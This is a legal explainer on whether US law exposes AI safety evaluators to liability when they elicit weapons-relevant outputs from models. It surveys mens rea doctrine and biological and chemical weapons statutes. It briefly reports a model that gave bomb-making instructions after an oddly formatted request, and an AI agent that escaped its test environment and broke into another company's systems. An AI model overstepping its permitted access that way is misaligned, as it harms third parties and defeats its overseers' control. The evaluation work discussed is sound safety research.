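# Legal protection for researchers who knowingly elicit hazardous outputs from AI models

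## What evaluators do and why the law is in doubt

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give meaningful help with serious harm, such as making a weapon. Evaluators, the people and organisations who run these tests, ask a model for weapons-relevant information and judge its answers. Several countries make it a crime to obtain, hold or pass on certain information about weapons, and their laws do not always exempt people who do so to make a technology safer. Legal protection for evaluators means the statutes, licences, contracts and official promises that keep them from being prosecuted, fined or sued for honest testing. This protection is currently piecemeal, and legislators wrote most of it for other people, such as laboratory scientists and exporters.

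### How an evaluation works, and who runs one

Elicitation is a deliberate effort to make a model show what it can do, including what it would normally refuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that AI scientists drew up after a conference in Singapore, describes it as necessary for assessing some hazards, and lists chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the capabilities to bring out. Evaluators need it because a model that refuses a plain request may comply with an unusual one. The agenda mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in an odd format, a flaw that researchers found only after release. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could themselves be sensitive to share, so the evaluator's technique can be hazardous as well as the model's answer.

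The cheapest kind of evaluation is a set of questions with graded answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes one in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such a score doesn't show whether the model would help a novice do anything in practice. To measure that, evaluators run uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.

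*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study that Amazon ran with a contractor, Nemesys Insights, to measure how much a model helps people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The team recruited people with little or no training in the relevant science and had them write attack plans. One group used only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists graded each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group it came from. This design let the team estimate separately how much the model helps someone starting from nothing and how much it improves an existing plan. Some model-assisted plans were rated equal to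 expert instruction, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

A lawyer would also notice that the study produced many attack plans, some written by people who never used the model, and that the graders then had to read them.

Developers do much of this work themselves. In 2025 several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Contractors supply weapons expertise that software companies lack. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference, though it used models from 2023. Academics have run tests in the classroom, and Gupta and colleagues cite an exercise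 in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information (information with both peaceful and harmful uses). Governments also test models. The Swiss developers of the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gave early access for evaluation to Spiez Lab, part of the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection.

These bodies differ in their legal position. A government laboratory may have statutory powers. A large developer has lawyers and usually the right to test its own model, while a small non-profit has at most a contract.

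### One evaluation, seven acts

Criminal statutes forbid particular acts rather than evaluation as such, so anyone checking whether a planned test is legal must first identify each act it involves.

| Act | What the evaluator does | Why it may need its own legal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Sends the model a request for weapons-relevant information | A request might amount to an attempt to obtain the information, even if the model refuses |
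| Receiving | Gets the model's answer | Some rules apply to obtaining information, whatever happens to it next |
| Storing | Keeps transcripts, logs and grades | Possession lasts as long as the file does |
| Sharing with colleagues | Lets other staff read the transcripts | A colleague's nationality can matter |
| Reporting to the developer | Sends hazardous output to the company that built the model | This is a disclosure to another organisation, perhaps in another country |
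| Publishing | Releases findings to anyone who wants them | The evaluator no longer controls who reads or uses them |
| Testing in a laboratory | Makes or handles something to see whether the answer works | Laws on pathogens, toxins and chemicals now apply, as well as laws on information |

An evaluator can do some of these and not others. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability evaluation, releases its code, redacted prompt templates and aggregate results, but keeps the harmful questions, raw outputs and interaction logs under controlled access. The paper reproduces one harmful response with the operational details blacked out. This is a sensible way to handle publication, but it doesn't address storage, because someone still holds the unredacted files.

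A small team is probably most likely to make a legal mistake unknowingly when sharing information, since showing a file to the person at the next desk does not feel like something with legal consequences. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, giving certain biological information to a foreign expert in a San Francisco office can be a deemed export, meaning a release inside the country that the law treats as an export to that person's country. It can require government authorisation, which may take a month or more.

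Laboratory testing is rarer and raises the most serious questions. Bengio and colleagues note that legal barriers and treaty obligations hinder research into whether AI-designed toxins work. An evaluator who examines only the transcript avoids the laws on handling dangerous materials but is still subject to the laws on information.

### The mental element, motive and three kinds of liability

Most serious crimes require both an act and a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Depending on the statute, this may be purpose (the person wanted the result), knowledge (she was aware of what she was doing or practically certain of what would follow), or only recklessness (she saw a serious risk and took it anyway).

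Most crimes are defined without reference to motive, the reason a person acts. Suppose a journalist carries a knife through an airport checkpoint to show that the screening is poor. If the offence is knowingly carrying a weapon past the checkpoint, the prosecutor has to show that the journalist knew about the knife. His hope of improving airport security is his motive, and it is no defence.

Evaluators are in roughly the journalist's position, but they are worse off in one respect because they keep careful records of what they knew. Marking a transcript as hazardous on a grading sheet is good scientific practice, but it also creates evidence that the evaluator knew the transcript was hazardous.

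Good motives sometimes matter. They may persuade a prosecutor not to pursue a case or a judge to pass a lighter sentence. A legislature can also write a purpose clause, which excludes peaceful, protective or research activity from an offence. The distinction between motive and mental element is less clear where a statute requires a purpose to cause harm, because an evaluator who is trying to prevent harm does not have that purpose. An evaluator's liability therefore depends heavily on which state of mind the offence requires and what that state of mind must concern.

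Evaluators can face criminal, civil and contractual liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may seek a prison sentence. Civil liability covers penalties that a public authority seeks and damages that a private party claims. The standard of proof is generally lower, and some civil penalties require no guilty state of mind. Contractual liability, a branch of civil liability, is owed to the other party to an agreement. For example, an evaluator who breaks a developer's terms of use may lose their account or face a claim for damages.

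A developer that agrees to a test gives up its own complaints about it, but it cannot give up the government's. This distinction is easy to miss when someone says that an evaluator "has permission".

### The warning in Box 2.3

Bengio and colleagues warn in Box 2.3 of their report that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish the results, "may risk inadvertently violating national security laws or treaties". They name two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They consider the risk especially acute for real-world uplift studies and give it as one reason researchers often use proxy tasks instead, which are harmless but need similar skills.

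The passage is a few sentences long and cites no statutes or cases, so it raises a concern more than it analyzes one. Its wording also needs clarifying, because treaties bind governments. A court case against a researcher would be brought under a national law, often one her country passed to carry out the treaty, and those laws differ between countries.

Evaluators rarely elicit hazardous output by accident, since eliciting it is their job, but they may still break the law inadvertently in two ways. An evaluator may not know that a law covers what she is doing, and ignorance of the law is generally no defence. She may also ask a question that looks harmless and get back something the law controls, which she discovers only by reading it. Where an offence requires knowledge, not having expected the output could help her much more than not having known the law.

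It is unclear how much testing the legal doubt has prevented. Bengio and colleagues call comprehensive studies of weapons uplift rare and expensive, but they mention legal and ethical constraints together, so it is hard to tell how much is due to the law alone. Amazon nonetheless ran and published its study. A plausible guess is that the doubt most often deters small outside groups with no lawyer to ask.

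As of October 2026, no evaluator is publicly known to have been prosecuted for eliciting hazardous output from an AI model. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI in September 2026 to ask about an agent that escaped its testing environment and broke into another company's systems. That incident involved computer intrusion, which is a separate legal problem from eliciting hazardous output.

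The lack of known prosecutions offers limited reassurance, because investigations that end without charges usually stay private. It also means there is no verdict on how weapons-information offences apply to an evaluator's transcripts. Claims about this, including those in Box 2.3, are therefore inferred from the statutes and from cases about other conduct.

### Laws that demand testing

Meanwhile, legislatures have started to require the same kind of testing whose legality is in doubt. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models with the widest reach. Since 2 August 2025, it has required them to evaluate those models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so they must store some record of their tests. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. According to the Future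 of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Signatories must also give those evaluators adequate access, which can include access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, the one most likely to return hazardous output.

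Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on these developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The catastrophic risks it lists include a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. From 1 January 2028, each covered developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess such risks. A developer that skips the annual audit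 faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The audit is separate from the risk assessment. An auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, and could do so without asking a model about weapons. But the auditor must receive all reasonably necessary materials, and some of those may contain hazardous output. More states, and perhaps Congress, may pass similar laws. The Korea Times reports that California enacted a law in September 2026 on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, and that six members of the House proposed mandatory security audits in July.

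A legal duty to test may not protect the person who carries it out. The argument that it should is that a legislature can hardly have meant to demand an act and punish it too, but this argument is weak where the demand and the prohibition come from different lawmakers. An EU regulation does not excuse a breach of American law, and an Illinois statute cannot excuse a federal crime. Under section 30 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the Act's duties add to those under other law and relieve nobody of them. Article 55 of the EU regulation contains no immunity for testers either. Both laws also place their main duties on developers, so an outside group that tests a model on its own initiative has no duty to cite and no protection under either law.

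### An invented case

The following case is made up, and its facts stay fixed so that each body of law can meet the same conduct.

A non-profit in the United States has six staff. Four are American. The other two are a British citizen and a South African citizen, and neither has US permanent residence. The group writes 200 questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It puts them all to a closed model, which runs on the developer's servers, under a contract that allows the testing. It then puts the same questions to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, running on the non-profit's own servers.

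The staff judge 40 of the 400 transcripts to be hazardous. They share those 40 with everyone in the office and send them to the closed model's developer. The non-profit later publishes a summary of its findings. It does no laboratory work and does not ask any government for permission.

The group has therefore done six of the seven acts in the table, and its contract addresses only some of them. The developer has agreed to receive questions about weapons. No agreement covers the open-weight model, which the non-profit runs on its own machines with no company involved. The two foreign colleagues have read the same 40 files as everyone else, and the non-profit has labeled those files "hazardous" in writing.

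## What the word "knowingly" requires

The non-profit's label on its 40 files matters because many federal crimes require that the defendant acted "knowingly". In American courts, this usually means that she knew the facts that make up the offence, whether or not she knew the law or meant well. In everyday English, knowingly doing something wrong also means understanding that it is wrong.

### Facts, and sometimes law

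The usual authority on "knowingly" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan sold guns without a federal licence. He had other people buy pistols for him, promised them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. There was no evidence that he knew of the licensing law. His offence required him to act "willfully", which the Court explained by contrasting it with "knowingly", the word Congress had used for other gun offences in the same statute. "Knowingly", the majority wrote, "merely requires proof of knowledge of the facts that constitute the offense", unless the statute's text dictates otherwise.

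Bryan's own conviction did not depend on that sentence, but lower courts apply it as the rule. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted it against Bernardino, who was appealing a conviction for smuggling arms. The smuggling statute required him to know that he was dealing with weapons and ammunition meant for export, but it did not require the further state of mind that he wanted the judge to include in the jury instructions.

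Suppose a statute made it a crime to knowingly possess instructions for a certain weapon. A prosecutor would have to show that the evaluator knew she had the file and knew what kind of material it contained. The "hazardous" label would be strong evidence of both. The prosecutor would not have to show that she had heard of the statute or wished anyone harm.

Courts still have to decide which facts the defendant must know, and they have often sided with defendants. Harold Staples owned a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. He said that it had never fired automatically for him and that he hadn't known it could. Although the statute did not mention a mental state, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof in *Staples v. United States* (1994) that he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. The Court reasoned that Americans have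 long owned guns lawfully, so owning one does not by itself give a person reason to expect regulation, as having hand grenades or dangerous drugs does.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* describes a limited group of strict liability offences, for which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant, and gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects. A prosecutor could argue that an evaluator's file of weapons instructions belongs in this group because it is more like a grenade than a rifle. For a serious felony this argument would probably fail, because *Staples* also treated a severe penalty as a reason to require knowledge. It has a better chance where the offence is regulatory and the penalty is small.

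Hamid Rehaif's case shows how the line between fact and law can be unclear. He came to the United States on a student visa, which expired after his university dismissed him. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court rules undocumented migrants must know immigration status* (2019), he stayed on, rented a gun and bought ammunition at a shooting range, and a jury convicted him under a law that bars people in the country unlawfully from having either. The Supreme Court reversed. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Court held that the government must prove the defendant knew both that he had a firearm and that he belonged to a barred group. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, *Rehaif v. United States*, starts from a presumption that Congress means to require a guilty state of mind for each element that turns innocent conduct into a crime.

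Whether someone is in the country unlawfully is partly a legal question, so one kind of legal mistake did count. Rehaif could not defend himself by saying he had never heard of the gun law, but he could say he thought he was still in the country lawfully. An evaluator who hands a file to her South African colleague would be in a similar position if the offence depended on his immigration status. Not knowing the rule wouldn't help her, but honestly believing that he had permanent residence might.

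In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court read "knowingly" to require knowledge of the law. Frank Liparota had bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who knowingly used or acquired food stamps in a way the law did not authorise, and the Court held that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unauthorised. Otherwise, it said, the statute would cover much apparently innocent behaviour. The majority in *Bryan* later treated *Liparota* as an exception based on the wording of the food stamp statute. If the definition of an offence includes words such as "not authorised", the government may therefore have to prove that an evaluator knew the conduct was unauthorised.

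### The Model Penal Code's four rungs

The Model Penal Code is a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for legislatures to copy. It has no legal force of its own, but many states based their criminal laws on it and federal judges use its terms. Section 2.02 ranks four states of mind. The evaluator in the right-hand column below works for the non-profit.

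| Mental element | What it means | An example from the evaluator's week |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is her conscious aim to do the act or bring about the result | She words a question so that the model will answer instead of refusing |
| Knowledge | She is aware of the relevant fact, or practically certain of the result | She keeps a transcript after grading it as hazardous |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She stores transcripts in a folder that she knows former staff can still open |
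| Negligence | She fails to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from reasonable care | She never checks whether a logging tool copies the transcripts to an outside server, and it does |

An evaluator's level of culpability depends on what her state of mind is about, and the same person can be at all four levels in one week. Her purpose is to obtain the hazardous information, not to arm anyone, so an offence that requires only a purpose to obtain it may well cover her.

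She might reply that her real purpose is to find out whether the model refuses, and that she would be just as pleased if it did. That is a fair point if she asks a plain question, but it is harder to make about elicitation, which is by definition an effort to get past the refusal.

The researcher's good reasons can count directly in her defence at the two lower levels of fault, recklessness and negligence. Under the Code, both require a risk that was unjustifiable given the nature and purpose of her conduct, so a jury could weigh the value of the test against the chance of a leak. Her reasons help only with risks, however. Under the Code, proof that she knew a fact also satisfies a requirement of recklessness, so she could not use the value of her research to escape an offence of recklessly possessing a file that she knew she had.

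### When a peaceful aim is no defence

The clearest Supreme Court example of a benign aim failing to excuse conduct concerns a terrorism law. Section 2339B of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign organisation that the Secretary of State has listed as terrorist. Support includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. When the Court considered the law, the maximum sentence was 15 years if nobody died as a result. Congress raised it to 20 in 2015.

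In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), two US citizens and six American organisations sued because they feared prosecution, though the government had not charged them. Some of them wanted to train members of the PKK, a listed Kurdish armed group, to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. The plaintiffs argued that when support consists of speech, the government should have to prove an intent to further the group's terrorism.

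Six justices disagreed, mainly because of the text. Congress had specified that the supporter must know that the organisation is on the list, or that it engages or has engaged in terrorism. The neighbouring sections, §§ 2339A and 2339C, require the person to know or intend that the support will go towards violent or other unlawful acts, and Congress had left those words out of § 2339B. The justices also found that nothing in the text allowed "knowingly" to mean more for speech than for money. The majority accepted that the law restricted speech because of its content, so it applied a stricter test than it would to a rule about conduct. It still upheld the law, deferring to a finding by Congress that any contribution to such a group assists its violence, for instance by freeing up other resources or lending it legitimacy.

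Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied the statute to this kind of teaching and advocacy only if the person knew or intended that it would assist terrorist acts. Under that reading, the plaintiffs' aims would have mattered a great deal.

The majority read § 2339B to cover support given to a listed group, or in coordination with it or under its direction, but not independent advocacy. The supporter must also know of the listing or of the group's terrorism. The Court made clear that it was not saying Congress could regulate independent speech that happens to benefit terrorists, or extend the same ban to domestic organisations. The non-profit does not deal with any listed group, and publishing a summary on its own initiative is not a service to one, even if a member later reads it.

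Section 2339B is a remote danger to most evaluators, and the case matters more for how the justices read the statute. If one weapons offence requires an intent to harm and a neighbouring one requires only that the person act "knowingly", a court will probably assume that Congress intended the difference, and an evaluator's protective aim won't be an excuse under the second offence.

### Not knowing that permission is missing

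*Humanitarian Law Project* suggests that the word "knowingly" offers evaluators little protection, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Xiulu Ruan v. United States* (2022) suggests it can offer more. Juries had convicted Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, both licensed doctors, of unlawfully dispensing drugs such as opioids. Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison and Kahn to 25. The statute, 21 U.S.C. § 841, makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally dispense a controlled substance "except as authorized". A regulation authorises a prescription if a doctor writes it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Ruan asked his trial judge to tell the jury that the government must prove he knew his prescriptions fell outside that authority. The judge refused and told the jury to judge him by generally accepted medical practice.

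All nine justices voted to set aside the appeals courts' judgments, and six agreed on the reasoning. A doctor who relies on the exception must first produce some evidence that he was authorised. The government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew he was acting without authorisation, or intended to do so. Prosecutors had proposed a less demanding test, whether the doctor made an objectively reasonable effort to stay within professional bounds. The majority rejected it because it would make guilt depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor thought. Still, the more unreasonable a defendant's claimed belief, the easier it is for the government to convince a jury that he knew he lacked authorisation.

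The majority relied partly on *Liparota* and *Rehaif*, and partly on *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), a case about a law against knowingly transporting or receiving sexually explicit videos of minors. The government had to prove that the defendant knew a performer was a minor, even though that was not the most grammatical reading of the law. This case is probably the closest of these to receiving a model's answer, because the crime can consist of receiving material with a certain content. It supports an evaluator who did not expect the controlled information she received, but it won't help her against a charge of keeping that information after she has read it.

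Strictly, *Ruan* decides only what § 841 means, but the U.S. Supreme Court gave four reasons that can be tested on other statutes, such as an imagined offence of possessing weapons information with an exception for authorised research. The first reason was that § 841 contains the words "knowingly or intentionally", and the imagined offence would probably have similar wording. The second was that authorisation separates blameworthy conduct from conduct that society needs. That is easier to argue for prescriptions than for transcripts about nerve agents, although an evaluator could point to the EU AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. The third was that § 841 carries a severe penalty, as an offence like the imagined one usually would.

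The majority's fourth reason was that the regulation on prescriptions is vague, so an honest doctor could easily violate it. An exception for "legitimate research" would be about as vague as "legitimate medical purpose", while a permit that names the people, the building and the materials would be specific. If this reasoning extends to research at all, it should apply more strongly to a loosely worded exception than to a precise licensing scheme. The Court did not hold this in *Ruan*; it is an inference from the majority's reasons.

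Justice Alito, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, argued that the majority had made a conceptual mistake, because a mental-state word applies to the elements of an offence and authorisation under § 841 is a defence. By tradition the defendant has to prove a defence, usually on the balance of probabilities. Alito complained that the majority had not said how many other defences should now be treated the same way, which left lower courts without guidance. His complaint is strong, because the majority said only that the clause was sufficiently like an element. Lower courts already disagreed to some extent, and Darryl K. Brown, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes their decisions on federal mental-state requirements as inconsistent and unpredictable.

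The non-profit also has a weaker argument than Ruan and Kahn, who had licences and disputed how far those licences went. The non-profit has no licence and knows it, so its staff could claim only that they thought they didn't need one. *Liparota* gives that claim some support where the statute itself says "not authorised", but *Bryan* weakens it elsewhere. An evaluator who has been charged should certainly raise *Ruan*, but it would be unwise to depend on it when planning a test.

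### "Willfully", wilful blindness and official assurances

"Willfully" generally requires more than "knowingly". In *Bryan* it meant that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, though he did not need to know which law he was breaking. He had used straw buyers and promised to file off serial numbers, which was good evidence that he knew. In some tax cases the Court has gone further and required proof that the defendant knew of the specific provision, because tax law is so technical that it could trap people trying to comply. The Court also required proof that a defendant who split up cash transactions to avoid a reporting rule knew that the splitting itself was illegal.

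Whether a statute says "knowingly" or "willfully" can decide a case. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the smuggling statute in Bernardino's appeal, which says "knowingly", from the penalty for breaking arms-export licensing rules, which says "willfully". An evaluator who honestly believes her test is lawful has a real defence to a charge of acting willfully, but that belief alone is no defence to a charge of acting knowingly. An email from her saying "this is probably illegal but somebody has to do it" would be close to a confession under a "willfully" statute.

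Courts treat refusing to look, which they call wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowing. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

An evaluator who sends thousands of transcripts to an automated grader because nobody has time to read them isn't trying to avoid knowing what they contain. But if she forbids her staff to open the files so that no one can later be said to have known, that looks very much like a deliberate step to avoid knowledge. Once the grader has flagged 40 files, anyone who reads the scores has a fair idea of what those files contain.

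A defendant who relied on an official's assurance that her conduct was legal may have a defence, called entrapment by estoppel, even if she knew every relevant fact. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. Ohio law gave the witnesses no such right, and the state convicted them for refusing. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police let demonstrators gather across the street from a courthouse, and the state then convicted their leader of picketing near it. The Supreme Court reversed convictions in both cases, reasoning that a government may not tell people that conduct is allowed and then punish them for it.

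The defence of reliance on an official's statement of the law is narrow. The official must generally be responsible for the law in question and must actually have said that the conduct was legal. The defendant must have relied on that statement reasonably, which is difficult to show if she left out an important fact when she asked. She normally bears the burden of proof. The version in section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code covers only official statements of the law, such as a court decision, an administrative grant of permission or an interpretation by the body that enforces the statute.

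An official's remark at a conference would probably not count as an assurance, and an agency's silence does not. A developer's written consent doesn't count because the developer is not the government. Federal courts have also been reluctant to let a state official's mistake excuse a federal crime. The non-profit has not asked any government for anything, so it currently has no assurance to rely on.

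### Five questions for any statute

*Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, lists three questions that regularly come up about a federal crime: whether the statute requires a mental state at all, which elements the requirement applies to, and what it means. An evaluator needs to settle some other points before and after those. They are easiest to see with an example, here an invented statute under which nobody may "knowingly possess instructions for making a listed weapon, except for authorised research".

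1. Which act does the statute forbid? Here it is possession. Storing the files is covered, and publishing a summary without instructions in it is not. Asking the model a question is not possession either, but the evaluator should check whether a separate provision on attempts would cover it.

2. What must the act concern? The object is instructions for making a listed weapon. The non-profit's word "hazardous" is its own grading category and may not match. Some of the 40 files may describe a weapon that isn't on the list. Some of the other 360 may contain instructions that the graders missed.

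3. What is the mental element, and which facts does it apply to? "Knowingly" applies to possession and, after *Staples* and *X-Citement Video*, very probably to the nature of the file as well. That is bad for the group where it read and labeled a file correctly. It is good for the group where a grader honestly missed what was there. If the statute had said "with intent to cause harm", the group would have a strong answer for every file.

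4. Is there an exception, and does it depend on purpose or on permission? Several weapons statutes have purpose clauses, while British law has a more open-ended defence of reasonable excuse. "Authorised research" seems to need someone's permission, and the statute or its regulations should say whose. The developer's contract covers the closed model only, and it would count as authorisation only if the law gave developers that power.

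5. Who must prove that the exception applies, or that it doesn't? Some statutes answer this expressly. If this one is silent, the group would cite *Ruan* and argue that the government must prove it knew it had no authorisation, and the prosecutor would cite the older rule that defendants prove their own defences. The group would have to produce some evidence of authorisation on either view, so it needs to have that evidence before the testing starts.

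## US offences concerning biological, chemical and other weapons

An evaluator who produces only text probably commits none of the main federal offences on biological and chemical weapons, because those offences involve making, holding or passing on germs, toxins or chemicals. A separate offence of teaching people to make weapons does cover information, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the pupil intends one. No court is publicly known to have tested this conclusion, and it would not hold if the evaluator made something in a laboratory or helped someone she knew to be planning an attack.

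The offences in the table below all come from the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Offence | What it concerns | Mental element | Does a research purpose help? | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 175(a) | Biological agents, toxins and delivery systems | Knowing conduct, "for use as a weapon" | Yes, if the research is genuine and peaceful | Up to life |
| § 175(b) | The same materials | Knowing possession | Only if it reasonably justifies the type and quantity | Up to 10 years |
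| § 175c | Smallpox virus | Knowing conduct | No, only government authority helps | 25 years to life |
| § 229 | Chemical weapons, including many toxic chemicals | Knowing conduct | Yes, if the type and quantity fit the purpose | Any term of years, or life or death if someone dies |
| § 842(p) | Information on making or using weapons | Intent that it serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends one | There is no research clause, but an honest researcher lacks that intent or knowledge | Up to 20 years |

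### Biological agents and computer files

Section 175(a) applies to a person who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". Under subsection (c), that phrase includes doing any of those things for purposes other than prevention, protection, bona fide research or other peaceful ends. The offence therefore depends on the person's reason for acting, which is irrelevant to most crimes. A scientist who knowingly grows a pathogen to test a vaccine is not growing it for use as a weapon.

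Section 175(b), which Congress added in October 2001, makes it a crime to knowingly possess one of these materials in a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify under the circumstances. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone meant to build a weapon. A person who sincerely wants to study a pathogen could break this rule by keeping far more of it than her study needs. She could argue from *Ruan*, the Supreme Court's decision on doctors' prescriptions, that the prosecutor must prove she knew the amount was unjustified, but a court could equally treat "reasonably justified" as a standard for the jury to apply.

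The same 2001 law rewrote subsection (c), which had listed what "for use as a weapon" did not include, to list what the phrase does include. A 2004 Congressional Research Service report describes the clause as exempting peaceful work, and this seems the better reading, though a strict reader might say that such work has lost its express exclusion.

The wording of § 175 also helps a defendant on the burden of proof. The definition of the offence includes the lack of a peaceful purpose, so the government should have to prove that the purpose was not peaceful. Congress made peaceful purpose an affirmative defence in §§ 176 and 177, which cover seizures and injunctions, but not in § 175. The person claiming an affirmative defence normally has to prove it.

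An evaluator with a transcript shouldn't need any of these arguments, because the definitions in 18 U.S.C. § 178 cover physical materials and equipment. A "biological agent" is a microorganism or infectious substance, or a natural, bioengineered or synthesized component of one, that can cause death, disease or certain other damage. A "toxin" is the toxic material or product of a living thing, or a recombinant or synthesized molecule. A "delivery system" is either a vector (an organism or molecule that can carry the agent to a host) or equipment specifically designed to spread an agent.

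Written instructions do not fit any of these definitions. A genetic sequence comes closer, because § 178 covers synthesized components and a laboratory needs a sequence to synthesize one. But a file containing the sequence is not a component, because it cannot infect anybody, though a strand of DNA with that sequence might qualify. A computer-drawn structure of a toxin also falls outside the definition, which requires the toxic material or the molecule itself.

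Other provisions support this physical reading. Section 175(b) excludes agents in their natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted. Section 176 lets the government seize and destroy the materials. The test of whether a quantity is justified is also hard to apply to a text file. When Congress wanted to regulate information about weapons, in § 842(p), it used the word "information".

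A prosecutor bringing a case based on text alone would probably rely on the verb "develops", because people speak of developing a thing before it exists. That argument is stronger for chemical designs, of which there is already a real example.

### Smallpox virus

Section 175c has no research clause. It forbids anyone to knowingly produce, engineer, synthesize, acquire, transfer, receive, possess, import, export or use variola virus, which causes smallpox. The only exception is for conduct by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A researcher who lacks that authority commits the offence, whatever her motives or facilities. The minimum sentence is 25 years, including for attempts and conspiracies.

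Congress explained why in findings that accompanied the 2004 law, declaring that private individuals and companies have no legitimate reason to hold the virus without explicit government authorisation. A researcher could not answer this by citing the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which created § 175. Congress stated there that it did not intend to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development", but that statement covers only "this Act", and the 2004 law created § 175c.

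The definition of variola virus includes any derivative of variola major, the more lethal form, that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of either form. A computer file with most of the genome in it is not a derivative of a virus in any biological sense, so the argument that it meets the definition because it "contains" the sequence is poor. Scientists also published variola genomes in the 1990s, so a court that accepted the argument would have to treat keeping ordinary scientific archives as a serious crime. Still, given the minimum prison sentence, an evaluator whose model returns a long variola sequence has good reason to call a lawyer before doing anything else with it.

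### Chemical weapons and Carol Anne Bond

Under 18 U.S.C. § 229, it is an offence to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, receive, stockpile, retain, own, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. According to *18 U.S.C. § 229F Definitions* (2023), the term covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to make them), as well as munitions and some equipment. It excludes chemicals intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the type and quantity is consistent with such a purpose".

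That exception applies only if the person actually intends a permitted purpose and the chemical is of a kind and amount that makes sense for it. Permitted purposes include any peaceful purpose related to research or several other activities, as well as purposes directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot is dangerous would do better to rely on the research purpose, because a prosecutor could argue that her work protects people from chemical weapons only indirectly.

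A molecular design doesn't meet the statutory definition of a toxic chemical, because a drawing of a molecule has no chemical action. *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (Arms Control Law, 2014) quotes the statute, which defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm "through its chemical action on life processes".

The leading case on § 229 is the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought a second toxic chemical online. On at least 24 occasions, she spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob to give her a rash. The friend's only injury was a burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with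 possessing and using a chemical weapon.

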